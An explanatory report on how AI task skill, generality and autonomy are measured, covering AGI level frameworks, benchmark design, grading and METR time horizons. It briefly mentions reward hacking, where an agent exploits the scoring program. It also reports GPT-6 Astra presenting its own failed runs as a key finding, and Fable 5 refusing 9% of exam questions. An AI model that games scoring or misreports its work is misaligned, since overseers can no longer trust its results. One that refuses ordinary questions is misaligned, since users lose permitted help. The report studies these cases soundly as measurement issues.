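# Measuring autonomy, generality and task skill in AI systems

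## Three properties and why they are measured apart

People who assess artificial intelligence (AI) systems want to measure three different properties. Task skill is how well a system performs a given task, judged against a stated standard. Generality is the range of tasks a system can do or learn. Autonomy is the extent to which a system acts without human direction or approval. Much of the difficulty in measuring these properties comes from tests whose scores rise with all three.

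A system can have a lot of one property and little of another. Stockfish, a chess program, plays better than any human but can do nothing else, so it has extreme task skill and almost no generality. A chatbot that only answers questions is much more general but less skilled. It can translate, explain a tax form and write a passable poem, often no better than an ordinary person could, and it has little autonomy because it does nothing until somebody types. A thermostat does only one trivial job, but it is highly autonomous in the plain sense of the word, because it switches the heating on and off for years without anyone's approval.

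The properties are still related in practice, because skill often limits how much autonomy is worth granting. A system that makes a mistake at every other step, for example, can't usefully work alone on a long task.

### Models, agents and tests

An AI model is a program that turns inputs into outputs, and a language model on its own produces only text. To do more, it needs a scaffold, which is software that gives it tools, memory and a loop in which to act. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) distinguishes an agent from a simple prompt by this loop, because it lets the system work in several steps, try different strategies and adjust to the results.

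Definitions of "agent" vary. *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, 2025) compares seven, the oldest of which covers anything that senses its environment and acts on it, including a thermostat. The definition in the glossary of the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an assessment by more than 100 experts, is much narrower. It limits the term to systems that perform complex tasks adaptively, use tools and pursue goals with little or no human oversight, and so combines skill with autonomy. *Defining AI Agents* (Lassiter and Bent, 2026) contrasts OpenAI's definition, which stresses that the system accomplishes tasks independently for the user, with Anthropic's, which stresses that the model directs its own process and choice of tools.

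A test's result can depend on whether it covers the model or the whole system. Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, prefer to test the whole system because that is what people will use. They concede that the result then depends on the scaffold, which is like saying a person becomes more intelligent by picking up a calculator. Testing only the model is also risky. *Questionnaire Responses Do not Capture the Safety of AI Agents* (2026) challenges the assumption that a model's answers to questions reveal how an agent built on it will behave, because the agent receives far longer and more complex inputs.

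Most published scores come from benchmarks, which are standardized tests on a fixed set of tasks. In *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) break a benchmark into a task and a metric that together stand for the phenomenon being measured. In GSM8K, for example, the phenomenon is multi-step mathematical reasoning, the task is a set of grade-school word problems, and the metric is an exact match with the correct answer. A benchmark has construct validity if it measures the property it is said to measure. Only 53.4% of the 445 benchmark papers that Bean and colleagues reviewed offered any evidence of construct validity.

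Part of that evidence comes from correlations. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) sets out the two classic requirements. Tests of the same ability should agree with one another (convergent validity), and they should agree less with tests of other abilities (discriminant validity). The second is hard to meet for these three properties. If scores on a supposed test of autonomy rise whenever a model gets better at programming, and never otherwise, the test probably measures programming skill.

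A low score can also mean that the testers did too little elicitation, which is the work of getting a model's best performance through better prompts, better tools or more attempts. Capability is what the system can do under good conditions. A score is a lower bound on it, because a better scaffold can raise the score with no change to the model.

A system's capability does not determine what it is permitted to do or what it actually does. Zheng, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Separating Capability from Permission*, compare an AI agent to an employee who is fully able to do a job but still needs a signature first. They rate technical ability and authorization on separate five-level scales. The ability rating sets the maximum authorization, and the risk of the job determines how much the agent gets within that limit. In a related case, Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude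 Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes two products with the same underlying model. Fable has strong safeguards on cybersecurity and biology, and organizations must apply for access to Mythos.

A system's behavior also depends on tendencies that researchers call propensities, such as how readily it takes risks. *A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement* (2026) argues that comparing a task's demands with a system's capabilities isn't enough to predict behavior, especially for agents that deal with people and other agents. The battery gives each test item a lower and an upper bound, so a system can have too much or too little of a tendency.

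These distinctions divide autonomy into separate quantities. Unaided ability is what a system can complete without a person's help. Permitted autonomy is how much it may do without a person's approval. Initiative is starting activity that no person or event has triggered. The thermostat has no initiative, because changes in temperature trigger everything it does.

### Levels of AGI

OpenAI's charter defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". This definition combines autonomy, skill and generality in a single threshold. "Levels of AGI" (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2024), a Google DeepMind paper first circulated in 2023, examines this definition and eight others, then separates the three properties.

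"Levels of AGI" classifies AI systems in a grid, with performance in the rows and generality in the columns. Performance is task skill, graded against people. Generality is the range of tasks on which a system reaches a given level of performance. The examples in the grid date from September 2023.

| Performance level | Standard | Narrow systems | General systems |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0: No AI | None | Calculator software | Amazon Mechanical Turk, where people do the work |
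| 1: Emerging | Equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled human | Simple rule-based systems | ChatGPT, Llama 2 |
| 2: Competent | At least the 50th percentile of skilled adults | Siri, Alexa | None yet |
| 3: Expert | At least the 90th percentile | Grammarly, DALL-E 2 | None yet |
| 4: Exceptional | At least the 99th percentile | Deep Blue, AlphaGo | None yet |
| 5: Superhuman | Better than all humans | AlphaFold, Stockfish | None yet |

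From level 2 up, systems are compared with adults who have the skill in question, so a test of written English uses only adults who are literate and fluent in English. A general system's level is the highest it reaches on most cognitive tasks. Morris and colleagues don't specify the tasks and decline to say what share counts as "most", though they expect it to be very high but below 100%. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), which scores several definitions of AGI, adds that the link between percentiles and levels needs further specification. The two axes are also less separate than the grid suggests, because generality counts tasks above a performance threshold, and raising that threshold lowers a system's generality.

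Autonomy is measured on a separate scale from the grid. At level 0, people do everything. At level 1 the AI is a tool for routine sub-tasks, at level 2 a consultant that takes a substantive role when a person calls on it, at level 3 an equal collaborator, at level 4 an expert that drives the work while people give guidance, and at level 5 a fully autonomous agent. Greater capability "unlocks" the higher levels, but Morris and colleagues treat the level as a choice about deployment, so a developer could build an AGI and choose not to let it act alone.

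### Agent profiles

Kasirzadeh and Gabriel profile agents on four scales: autonomy, generality, efficacy and goal complexity. Efficacy covers how much a system can affect its environment and how consequential that environment is. Goal complexity ranges from a single direct aim to goals that the system must break into many competing parts. Autonomy and generality each have five levels above zero. The "principal" in the autonomy scale is whoever directs the system.

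| Level | Autonomy (A) | Generality (G) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Acts only as the principal dictates | Can do no task in any domain |
| 1 | Does one automated task; the principal directly oversees the rest | Masters one specific task, such as a single game |
| 2 | Does a range of tasks; the principal stays ready to take over | Masters a closely related set of tasks |
| 3 | Does most tasks alone; needs input on critical decisions | Works across several domains that call for different abilities |
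| 4 | Does all tasks alone in certain circumstances | Works across the majority of human cognitive domains |
| 5 | Does all tasks without oversight | Does the entire suite of human cognitive tasks |

The examples show that the properties vary separately in real products. The Waymo self-driving car gets A.4 for autonomy and G.2 for generality, while ChatGPT-3.5 gets A.2 and G.3, so the car is more autonomous but less general. AlphaGo, the Go program, gets A.3 and G.1.

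Kasirzadeh and Gabriel object that Morris and colleagues classify systems as either narrow or general, although generality comes in degrees and forecasting a system's impact requires knowing the degree. The objection is right about the grid but less fair to the underlying definition, since a "range of tasks" can be wider or narrower. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's finer grades do not always help either, because ChatGPT-3.5 and the later Claude 3.5 Sonnet with tools both get G.3. In Google DeepMind's follow-up to the grid, Burnell and colleagues go further toward measuring generality by degree. They propose to score a system on ten cognitive faculties, such as memory and reasoning, and compare it on each with a broad sample of adults.

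The four-part profile has no scale for task skill. The only sign of AlphaGo's world-class play in its ratings is the word "masters" in the definition of G.1. The autonomy scale also partly measures generality, because it depends on how many tasks a system automates. Read literally, a thermostat could be rated A.1, because it automates one task, or A.5, because it does all of its tasks without oversight. AlphaGo's A.3 rating makes sense only if "most tasks" means most of the tasks within Go.

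### One agent on both scales

One example is Claude Fable 5.2, released in November 2026, running in Claude Code, Anthropic's scaffold for programming. It fits fairly clearly in the general column of the Morris grid, but its row is harder to decide. Anthropic reports that in testing the model solved two open problems in the physics of black holes and formalized the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 30 hours, which is beyond nearly all skilled adults. Yet *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested it and five other models on real tasks from the research group Epoch AI, and none met the standard that Epoch sets for its employees. *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the business professor Ethan Mollick, who calls the model "almost" AGI, or "jagged AGI".

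Level 2, Competent AGI, is probably the right row. It requires the performance of a median skilled adult, and an employer's standard can be well above that. But the rating also requires this performance on most cognitive tasks. Burnell and colleagues found large gaps in the available tests of attention, learning, metacognition (monitoring one's own thinking) and social cognition, so nobody can settle the rating on present evidence.

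On the other framework, Claude 3.5 Sonnet with tools had already reached A.3 and G.3. Fable 5.2 in Claude Code plausibly reaches A.4 when a user lets it finish whole jobs within set limits. It also plausibly reaches G.4 if it can handle most cognitive domains, but that is hard to check because the same tests are missing.

The frameworks describe the change since the first ChatGPT differently. Morris and colleagues class both systems as general, so the whole advance appears as a rise in performance from level 1 to level 2. The profiles show greater autonomy and generality, along with higher efficacy and goal complexity, but don't show skill separately.

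Researchers also disagree about how to assign levels of autonomy. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel assign a level to the agent, though it can change with the agent's tools and setting. Morris and colleagues assign a level to each use. On their scale, Fable 5.2 is a consultant when a programmer asks it for one function, and closer to an expert when it runs a long software migration and engineers comment on the results. They also expected full autonomy to arrive with Exceptional AGI or beyond, but developers have given agents long stretches of unsupervised work well before that. This doesn't quite refute the forecast, because their level 5 assumes an agent that stays aligned with human intentions without constant oversight and consults people when appropriate. An agent can act alone without meeting either condition. Other schemes grade autonomy by the user's remaining role, which in Feng and colleagues'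 scheme ranges from operator to observer.

Measuring the three properties separately matters in practice because some proposals would allow systems that are high on one or two of them but not on all three; the physicist Anthony Aguirre defines AGI as the combination of autonomy, generality and intelligence. Such a rule could permit a superhuman protein-folding program because it is narrow, and a chatbot that answers expertly on any subject because it doesn't act alone. Whoever enforces the rule has to show that a particular property is low, which they can't do with a score that blends all three. A low rating also may not last, because adding tools, memory or better reasoning can change an agent's profile even when the base model stays the same, as Kasirzadeh and Gabriel point out. A skilled and general chatbot could be rated passive in an inspection and become an agent the next day, once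 somebody writes a scaffold for it.

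## Task skill and what a test score shows

Counting a system's successes on a task means little without a standard, even though it makes task skill look like the easiest of the three properties to measure. Testers use several standards: the share of correct answers, a rank among people, how often judges prefer the system's work to an expert's, or an estimate of ability on a separate scale.

The most common measure of task skill is the share of questions a system answers correctly. Timothy B. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, tracks this share on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of subjects from history to genetics, where the best scores rose from 43.9% for GPT-3 in 2020 to 90.2% for GPT-4.1 in 2025. Such scores are easy to read but hard to compare across tests, because a score of 60% on easy questions may show less skill than 20% on hard ones, and random guessing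 scores 25% on MMLU.

A rank among people is easier to interpret, which is why "Levels of AGI" uses percentiles of skilled adults. But the rank still depends on how difficult the task is. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra wins 98% of runs at the base difficulty of Slay the Spire, a card-based strategy video game. At the hardest difficulty it wins 17%, while top human players win an estimated 85%.

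Preference judgments suit work that has no single right answer. Judges choose the better of two pieces of work, and testers can turn many such choices into an Elo rating, a scale from chess on which the gap between two ratings predicts how often each side wins. On GDPval-AA, a test of office work, Claude Fable 5 is rated 1,932 and its predecessor, Opus 4.8, is rated 1,890, according to The Decoder. Under the usual Elo formula, that 42-point gap means judges should prefer Fable 5's work about 56% of the time.

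### Item response theory

A percentage depends both on how able the test-taker is and on how hard the questions are. Item response theory, which psychologists developed for exams, estimates the two separately. It gives each test-taker an ability θ and each question, or item, a difficulty b on the same scale. The probability of a correct answer is

P = 1 / (1 + exp(−a(θ − b)))

where a, the item's discrimination, sets how steeply success rises with ability. When ability equals difficulty, P is 50%. With a = 1 and ability one unit above difficulty, P = 1 / (1 + 0.368), or about 73%. One unit below, it is 27%. If a = 2, the same one-unit advantage gives 88%.

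Suppose a system with θ = 1 takes two tests on which every item has a = 1. On the first, all items have a difficulty of 0, so the system should score 73%. On the second, half the items have a difficulty of 0 and half have a difficulty of 2, so it should score 50%. Its ability is the same in both cases, and anyone who knows the difficulties can recover θ = 1 from either score. Analysts usually don't know the difficulties in advance, so they start with a record of which systems got which items right, then search for the abilities and difficulties that make this record most probable.

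Elo ratings use the same curve, with an opponent's rating in place of an item's difficulty. The Epoch Capabilities Index, which Epoch AI uses to combine many benchmarks into one score, fits a similar curve to whole benchmarks instead of single items.

The scale's zero point is arbitrary, because adding 5 to every ability and every difficulty leaves all the probabilities unchanged. An ability of 1 therefore has meaning only in relation to the items and systems in the analysis. Accounting for guessing requires an extra term, which raises the 73% in the example to 80% on a four-choice question with a 25% floor. A more serious limit is that the basic model assumes one ability explains performance on all the items. Benchmark scores tend to rise together, but the exceptions matter when two systems are close. In *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, Jaeho Lee reports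 that Astra leads Claude Fable 5.1 by 166 to 164 on the overall index but trails it by 164 to 167 on software engineering.

### Saturation and Humanity's Last Exam

The same curve explains why a nearly solved test stops being informative. With a = 1, raising a system's ability from the items' difficulty to one unit above it adds 23 percentage points to its score, while raising it from four units above to five adds about one point, from 98.2% to 99.3%. Researchers call a benchmark saturated when the leading systems have reached this flat part of the curve, or when mistakes in the test prevent higher scores. About 6.5% of MMLU's questions contain errors, so its practical ceiling is near 93%. As Timothy Lee points out, frontier models since 2024 have all scored between 88% and 93%, a range so narrow that the differences could be noise. Harder tests also become saturated. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*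 reports a score of 98% on FrontierMath Tier 4, the hardest part of a test of research-level mathematics.

Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 difficult questions across many disciplines, was created because AI models were scoring close to the maximum on earlier tests. The paper that introduced it in early 2025 reported a best score of 8% on the full set. In November 2026, Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* reported 74.2% with tools.

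The rise in scores overstates the improvement for two reasons. The exam's makers kept only questions that leading models of the time got wrong, which guaranteed low scores at first. The early models also worked without tools. *Humanity's Last Exam*, a summary of Anthropic's tests, reports that Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model from April 2026, scored 56.8% without tools and 64.7% with web search and the ability to run code. If tools help Fable 5.2 by a similar amount, they explain roughly eight of the 66 points, and most of the rise is real improvement on questions of this kind. The remaining room for improvement is harder to estimate, because any faulty questions put the highest achievable score below 100%.

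### Leaked answers

Language models learn largely from internet text, so their training data may include a published question and its answer. A correct response may then show memory instead of skill, a problem researchers call contamination. A model with web search can also look up the answer. When Anthropic tested Mythos Preview with tools, it blocked sites known to discuss the exam, had another model check every transcript for retrieved answers, and marked confirmed cases as wrong. These steps can't prevent the model from using answers it memorized in training.

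New tasks are a better safeguard against agents having already learned the answers. AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* describes a test built on the main research questions of two unpublished papers, so the answers were not online.

Slay the Spire is almost a decade old and models have a lot of prior knowledge of it, so Epoch AI also tested them on its 2026 sequel. Mantell and Stewart report that GPT-6 Astra wins 35% of runs at the sequel's hardest setting, compared with 17% in the original. However, the sequel's hardest setting is easier, and top human players win about 95% of runs there. The logistic curve allows a rough correction for difficulty. With a = 1, Astra is 3.3 units of ability below top players in the original and 3.6 units below them in the sequel. The gap is slightly wider in the sequel, as expected if prior knowledge helps Astra in the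 original. Top players have also had years to practice the original, which complicates the comparison.

### Human baselines

A claim that a system performs "at human level" depends on which humans took the test, how many there were and how hard they tried. If the human baseline comes from a few hurried volunteers, a mediocre system can beat it.

Good baselines are expensive. METR, which times programmers to measure how long tasks take people, pays them at least $50 an hour. Timothy Lee calculates that one attempt at a 160-hour task would cost at least $8,000, and he doubts that many experienced programmers would leave their jobs for weeks to attempt one.

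The time limit can also determine whether AI agents or people score higher. On seven research-engineering tasks from 2024, the best AI agents scored four times as high as human experts when both had two hours. With eight hours, the experts narrowly beat the agents. Either result alone would have been misleading about who was better at the work.

### Automatic grading

Human grading is slow and costly, so many testers use a language model as the judge. The Remote Labor Index provides the most informative check on this practice. It tests whether AI agents can complete real freelance projects. Human evaluators compare each result with a paid professional's work, and the "automation rate" is the share of projects on which the AI's work is at least as good.

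Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* (July 2026) describes an attempt to replace those evaluators with an AI agent that opens and inspects the files. The developers adjusted its passing threshold on four earlier systems until it agreed with the human rate of 3.3%. They then applied it to two newer models:

| Model | Human graders passed | Automatic judge passed |
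|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 6.25% | 17.9% |
| Opus 4.8 | 8.33% | 18.8% |

The judge still ranked the models in nearly the right order, with a rank correlation of 0.90, so it could be used to track progress, but not to estimate how much work a client would accept.

A likely reason appears in one project, where the client wanted a 3D model and realistic images of a redesigned bathroom. GPT-5.5 delivered an attractive picture from an image generator and a malformed 3D model. A judge can detect the model's flaws only by opening the file in the right program and examining the geometry, and current agents are weak at operating such software. In a related finding from November 2026, Hong reported that models preferred their own output to better work by people. Automatic grading may therefore become less accurate as models improve, if their work becomes more convincing faster than the judges become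 more thorough.

### GDPval and the Remote Labor Index

GDPval, which OpenAI released in September 2025, tests models on the kind of work that professionals in 44 occupations do. Professionals with an average of 14 years of experience wrote the tasks, and other experts compare the AI's work with a professional's without knowing which is which. The Remote Labor Index, released a month later, also uses a professional's work as its standard, but the two benchmarks gave very different impressions of the same generation of models.

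| | GDPval | Remote Labor Index |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks | 220 in the main public set, from 44 occupations | 240 freelance projects in 23 fields |
| What counts as success | Experts rate the work better than or equal to the professional's | Evaluators rate the work at least as good as the professional's, and acceptable to a client |
| Best score at launch | 47.6% | 2.5% |
| Latest top score | About 74% | 41.3% |

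Gizmodo reported the launch result for GDPval, which came from Claude Opus 4.1, a model that did especially well on formatting and slide layout. In OpenAI's later results, the top model scored about 74%. On the Remote Labor Index, the Center for AI Safety reported 15.8% for Fable 5 in July 2026, and Anthropic reported 41.3% for Fable 5.2, running at high effort, in November. The November score amounts to about 99 of 240 projects, up from six at the launch.

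The choice of tasks probably explains most of the difference. Freelance projects include animation, architecture and audio work, so an agent often has to operate specialized software and deliver files that a client can use. The projects are also large. Epoch AI's *Remote Labor Index* puts the whole set at more than 6,000 hours of professional work, and Scale AI, which helped build the benchmark, gives a median of about 11.5 hours and $200 per project. However, the agents' success rate does not fall on projects that took professionals longer.

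A score also depends on the resources the agent had. In the July tests, each agent had up to 24 hours, more than 30 professional programs, and a second agent that criticized its work until it approved the work or the budget ran out. The budget was $50 per project for most models and $150 for Fable 5, which costs more to run. The $150 cap is not far below the median fee for the human.

Neither benchmark measures a whole job. Brand and Burnham (2026), in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, expect progress on both to correlate with real usefulness. But they argue that the tasks are too well defined and self-contained for a high score to imply that AI could take over a profession. For each task, someone has already decided what needs doing, written the brief and collected the files.

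### Epoch AI's test on its own work

Epoch AI tried to include more of that surrounding work by testing models on its own staff's tasks. The first round, in October 2026, had 11 tasks in five areas: graphic design, short research reports, interactive data tools, research on AI data centers, and research design. Each model got roughly the context a new employee would get, along with its own workspace and Google account. It made one attempt at each task, with no human help. Staff graded the results by hand against a rubric of what they would expect from a colleague.

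Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra tied for the highest score, meeting 65% of the rubric on average. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) warn in *We tried to automate Epoch* that this does not mean the models are 65% of the way to automation, because they may have met the easier requirements and missed the hard ones. In one pilot experiment, Astra set the limit on output length so low that 22% of runs returned no answer, then presented these failures as a key finding about the models it was testing. An error like that could make a report unusable even if most of the experiment was done correctly. Epoch would have rejected or revised every piece of work in the set, but it had already dropped one basic charting task because Fable 5.1 usually got it right the first time.

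In November, Hong reported on six models, including Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra. These two were roughly tied at the top of the Epoch Capabilities Index, but on the work tasks Fable 5.2 averaged about 82% and Astra 65%. Two Claude models analyzed a data center at the level of a contractor, though no model met the higher employee standard. On the research tasks, models tended to reuse existing ideas, settle for their first attempt and struggle to identify the important findings.

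A 17-point gap between models with nearly equal index scores is strong evidence that the index leaves out something that matters at work. It is weaker evidence about work in general, because the tasks come from one small organization and there are only 11 of them, so a 50-point change on one task moves the average by about 4.5 points.

### Task, standard and conditions

The results so far support the view that skill is always relative to a task, a standard and a set of conditions. A stricter test is to change one of these and see whether the systems rank differently.

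Changing the tasks can reverse the ranking of two models. Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, tested models on 206 tasks in fields such as chip design, biology and quantitative trading, where they expect advanced AI to have the most impact. GPT-6.2 Astra came first, although Fable 5.2 had clearly beaten it on Epoch's work.

Grading identical work by a different standard can also change the result. AA-Briefcase tests agents on projects that take weeks and involve thousands of scattered emails, messages and data files. In Anthropic's results, Fable 5.2 met 66.1% of the rubric and another model met 61.2%, but the other model had a slightly higher Elo rating for preference, 1,800 against 1,785. Requiring complete success instead of giving partial credit changes the score much more. The Decoder's *New benchmark exposes how badly AI struggles with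 real knowledge work* reports that the earlier Fable 5 had the best rubric score of any model then tested, yet met every requirement on only 3% of tasks.

Test conditions can matter just as much. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, an interactive reasoning test. *GPT-6 Astra scores 62.7% on interactive reasoning benchmark* (Buntz, 2026) reports 62.7% for the same model in the benchmark's standard scaffold. Safeguards can also affect scores. Fable 5 refused 9% of the questions on Humanity's Last Exam, and its reported score of 53% includes Opus 4.8's answers to those questions. *Claude Fable 5’s Benchmark Problems* notes that Fable 5 ranked at or near the top in tests that allowed this substitution, but dropped significantly where testers counted refusals as failures.

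Some results don't depend on the exact test conditions or the grader. Stockfish beats every human at chess under any reasonable time limit, and a computer-checked proof is correct whoever grades it. The choice of task and test conditions matters most when two systems are close, as Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra are on Epoch's index, and which of those two is more skilled depends on the work.

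## The time horizon, task difficulty in hours of human work

METR, a research non-profit, measures the difficulty of a task by how long a human expert needs to complete it. An AI system's time horizon is the length of task, measured in expert time, at which it should succeed at a stated rate, usually 50%. An AI agent with a two-hour horizon has about an even chance of completing a task that takes an expert two hours, at least if the task resembles the software tasks in METR's tests.

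METR's chart of time horizons against release dates has become one of the best-known pictures of AI progress. The hours on it measure task difficulty by how long the work takes humans, though many people misread them as the time an agent can work alone.

### How METR calculates a horizon

METR first times people on the tasks. According to its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR pays professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, with about five years of relevant experience on average, to work as quickly as they can. They generally get the same instructions and tools as the AI agents. There are usually about four attempts per task, according to Nguyen and Fithian's *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026). METR discards the failures and takes the geometric mean of the successful times, which gives slow attempts less weight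 than an ordinary average does. If one person needs an hour and another needs four, the geometric mean is two hours and the ordinary average is two and a half.

To test the agent, METR staff first choose a scaffold and fix spurious failures on a small development set. They then run the agent six times on each task in the main set, with limits on time and tokens (the units of text a model processes). A program scores each run as a success or a failure. Reviewers check suspicious runs for reward hacking, in which an agent exploits the scoring program instead of doing the task.

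The result is a record of successes and failures on tasks of known length, to which METR fits a logistic curve:

log(p / (1 − p)) = α − β log₂(t)

Here p is the probability of success on a task that takes a person time t, and the logarithm on the left is natural. α reflects the agent's ability, and the slope β sets how much each doubling of task length lowers its chances. Item response theory uses the same curve, but with a difficulty estimated from the answers instead of the logarithm of human time. When p is 50%, the left side is zero, so the 50% horizon is the time at which log₂(t) = α/β.

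Suppose an agent has a 50% horizon of four hours and a slope of 0.6. A one-hour task is two doublings shorter, so the log-odds of success are 2 × 0.6 = 1.2 and p = 1 / (1 + e^−1.2), or 77%. On a 16-hour task, two doublings longer, p is 23%. At the 80% horizon, the log-odds are log(0.8 / 0.2) = 1.39, so the task must be 1.39 / 0.6 = 2.3 doublings shorter than four hours, or about 48 minutes. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), which introduced the method, found roughly the same fivefold gap between the two horizons in the models it tested.

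A model that succeeds on half the tasks of a given length often succeeds every time on some and fails every time on others. METR gives the example of GPT-5, whose horizon was then estimated at about two hours and 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Across METR's data, Nguyen and Fithian found that 83% of the sets of repeated runs were all successes or all failures, while a statistical model that treats runs as independent would predict about 60%. Rerunning a failed task will therefore often produce another failure.

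The curve is least trustworthy at high success rates. In the example, it puts the 98% horizon under three minutes, but METR's data can't support such a figure. In a note for METR, Thomas Kwa, who co-wrote the original paper, estimates that measuring a 99% horizon would take about 300 highly diverse tasks at each length, with almost no faulty ones. If 2% of the tasks were broken, every system would have a 99% horizon of zero. High success rates matter because some work, Kwa thinks, isn't worth automating below 98%.

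### What the hours measure

METR describes a time horizon as a measure of task difficulty, not of how long an agent can act autonomously. The curve is fitted without using the agent's working time, and agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. An agent with a four-hour horizon may finish a task that takes a person four hours in less than one hour. Agents can also run for much longer than their horizon, and one with a ten-minute horizon could work for a month on a series of ten-minute tasks.

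Kwa describes the horizon as the amount of serial human labor that an AI can replace with a 50% success rate. Serial labor is work that people can't split up among themselves. METR would count 1,000 one-hour math problems as a one-hour task done 1,000 times, because 1,000 people, or 1,000 copies of an AI, could each take one. METR's typical long task is more like debugging a complex system, where each fix reveals new problems that make sense only to someone who knows what has already been tried.

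In the worked example, the agent with the four-hour horizon should solve about 770 of the 1,000 math problems. By the same curve, its chance of completing a single coherent task of 1,000 hours is less than 1%, though this estimate extrapolates far beyond the data.

METR's *Time Horizon 1.1*, which announced a larger set of tasks in January 2026, describes the method as a way of measuring "autonomous capabilities". The description is fair if "autonomous" means unaided, since nobody helps the agent during a run. But METR starts every run and sets its limits, so the result doesn't measure how much autonomy the agent is permitted or how much initiative it takes. The horizon also rises when a model becomes a better programmer, so it is a poor way to separate unaided ability from task skill.

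Very long horizons would be ambiguous even as a measure of unaided ability. Most human projects that last months involve other people, but when Kwa wrote, none of METR's tasks involved an extended exchange with a person. Kwa therefore thinks there is no right answer to whether a three-year horizon would mean that an AI could complete a three-year project alone or only with the usual feedback from a manager.

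Human time also predicts difficulty for AI better in some fields than in others. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) found horizons 40 to 100 times shorter for visual computer use, such as clicking through websites, than for software and reasoning. Models could answer questions about hour-long videos more than half the time, but METR doubted that a time horizon was the right measure there, because a person needs an hour to watch the video however easy the question is. Kwa notes that OpenAI found no correlation between a job's price and a model's success rate on SWE-Lancer, a benchmark of paid freelance programming jobs. Price should roughly track an engineer's hours, and Kwa doesn't know why it didn't predict success. METR expects horizons on all economically valuable tasks to range over several orders of magnitude, so "a model's time horizon" is shorthand for its horizon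 on one collection of mostly software tasks.

### The trend and the November 2026 update

The original paper, from March 2025, used 170 tasks and found that the horizon of the leading models had doubled about every seven months since 2019. Kwa considers this rate of growth more important than any single model's horizon. Extrapolating the trend gave 2030 as the year AI would reach a horizon of one work month, or 167 hours.

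Version 1.1 added 73 tasks and removed 15, for a total of 228. METR re-estimated 14 models, including these:

| Model | 50% horizon, original tasks | 50% horizon, version 1.1 | 95% interval, version 1.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | 5.4 minutes | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 minutes | 60 minutes | 32 to 106 minutes |
| o3 | 94 minutes | 121 minutes | 74 to 201 minutes |
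| GPT-5 | 138 minutes | 214 minutes | 117 to 480 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 minutes | 320 minutes | 170 to 729 minutes |

The estimates for older models went down and those for newer models went up, so progress looked faster. The estimated doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131, and the estimate since 2024 fell from 109 days to 89. METR attributes the change mainly to the new tasks, which probably come from a slightly different distribution of difficulty. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (2026) points out that the two versions share 155 tasks, so they confirm each other less strongly than two independent sets of tasks would.

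By early 2026, the best agents solved too many of METR's tasks for the set to measure their time horizons precisely. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, reports METR's estimate of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. When a model solves nearly every task, a few results on the longest ones determine where its success curve crosses 50%. In May, METR warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

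METR published new results on November 20, 2026, in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). The update added more open-ended tasks and tasks that METR estimates would take people far longer than the old ones. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra and other recent models can now finish tasks that take a person about a work week, and that the time horizon is doubling roughly every 3.6 months.

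A horizon that doubles every 3.6 months grows tenfold in a year, compared with a little more than threefold at the original rate. In January, Cotra, who now works at METR, forecast a leading horizon of 24 hours by the end of 2026, with a one-in-five chance that it would exceed 40. If a work week is 40 hours, the outcome is near the top of that range. At the same pace, the horizon would pass one work month around the middle of 2027, about three years ahead of the original projection. However, the newest horizons depend on METR's estimates of how long the added tasks would take people.

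### Tasks that need judgment

The update also included tasks on which success is a matter of judgment. In one, METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its researchers scored the proposals. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR's staff considered none of the proposals useful. In another, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people.

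One likely reason is that developers train models with reinforcement learning, which rewards successful attempts and works best when a program can check whether an attempt succeeded, as in coding and mathematics. METR scores its main tasks automatically, so a program must be able to check those too. Kwa acknowledges that a developer can turn anything a program can grade into a training exercise, which makes it hard to build such a benchmark without overestimating performance in real work.

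Many competent engineers would probably fail to design an evaluation that METR would want to use, too. Still, the result fits with the models' trouble identifying important findings in Epoch AI's tests. A work-week horizon does not mean that an agent can replace a researcher for a week, because researchers spend part of their week deciding what is worth doing.

### How accurate the horizons are

METR treats the human time for each task as exact, although it often comes from a few attempts or an estimate. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) accounted for the uncertainty in these times, which widened the confidence intervals by 14%. A systematic error as large as the typical spread between people would raise or lower every horizon by a factor of 2.3. But the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis.

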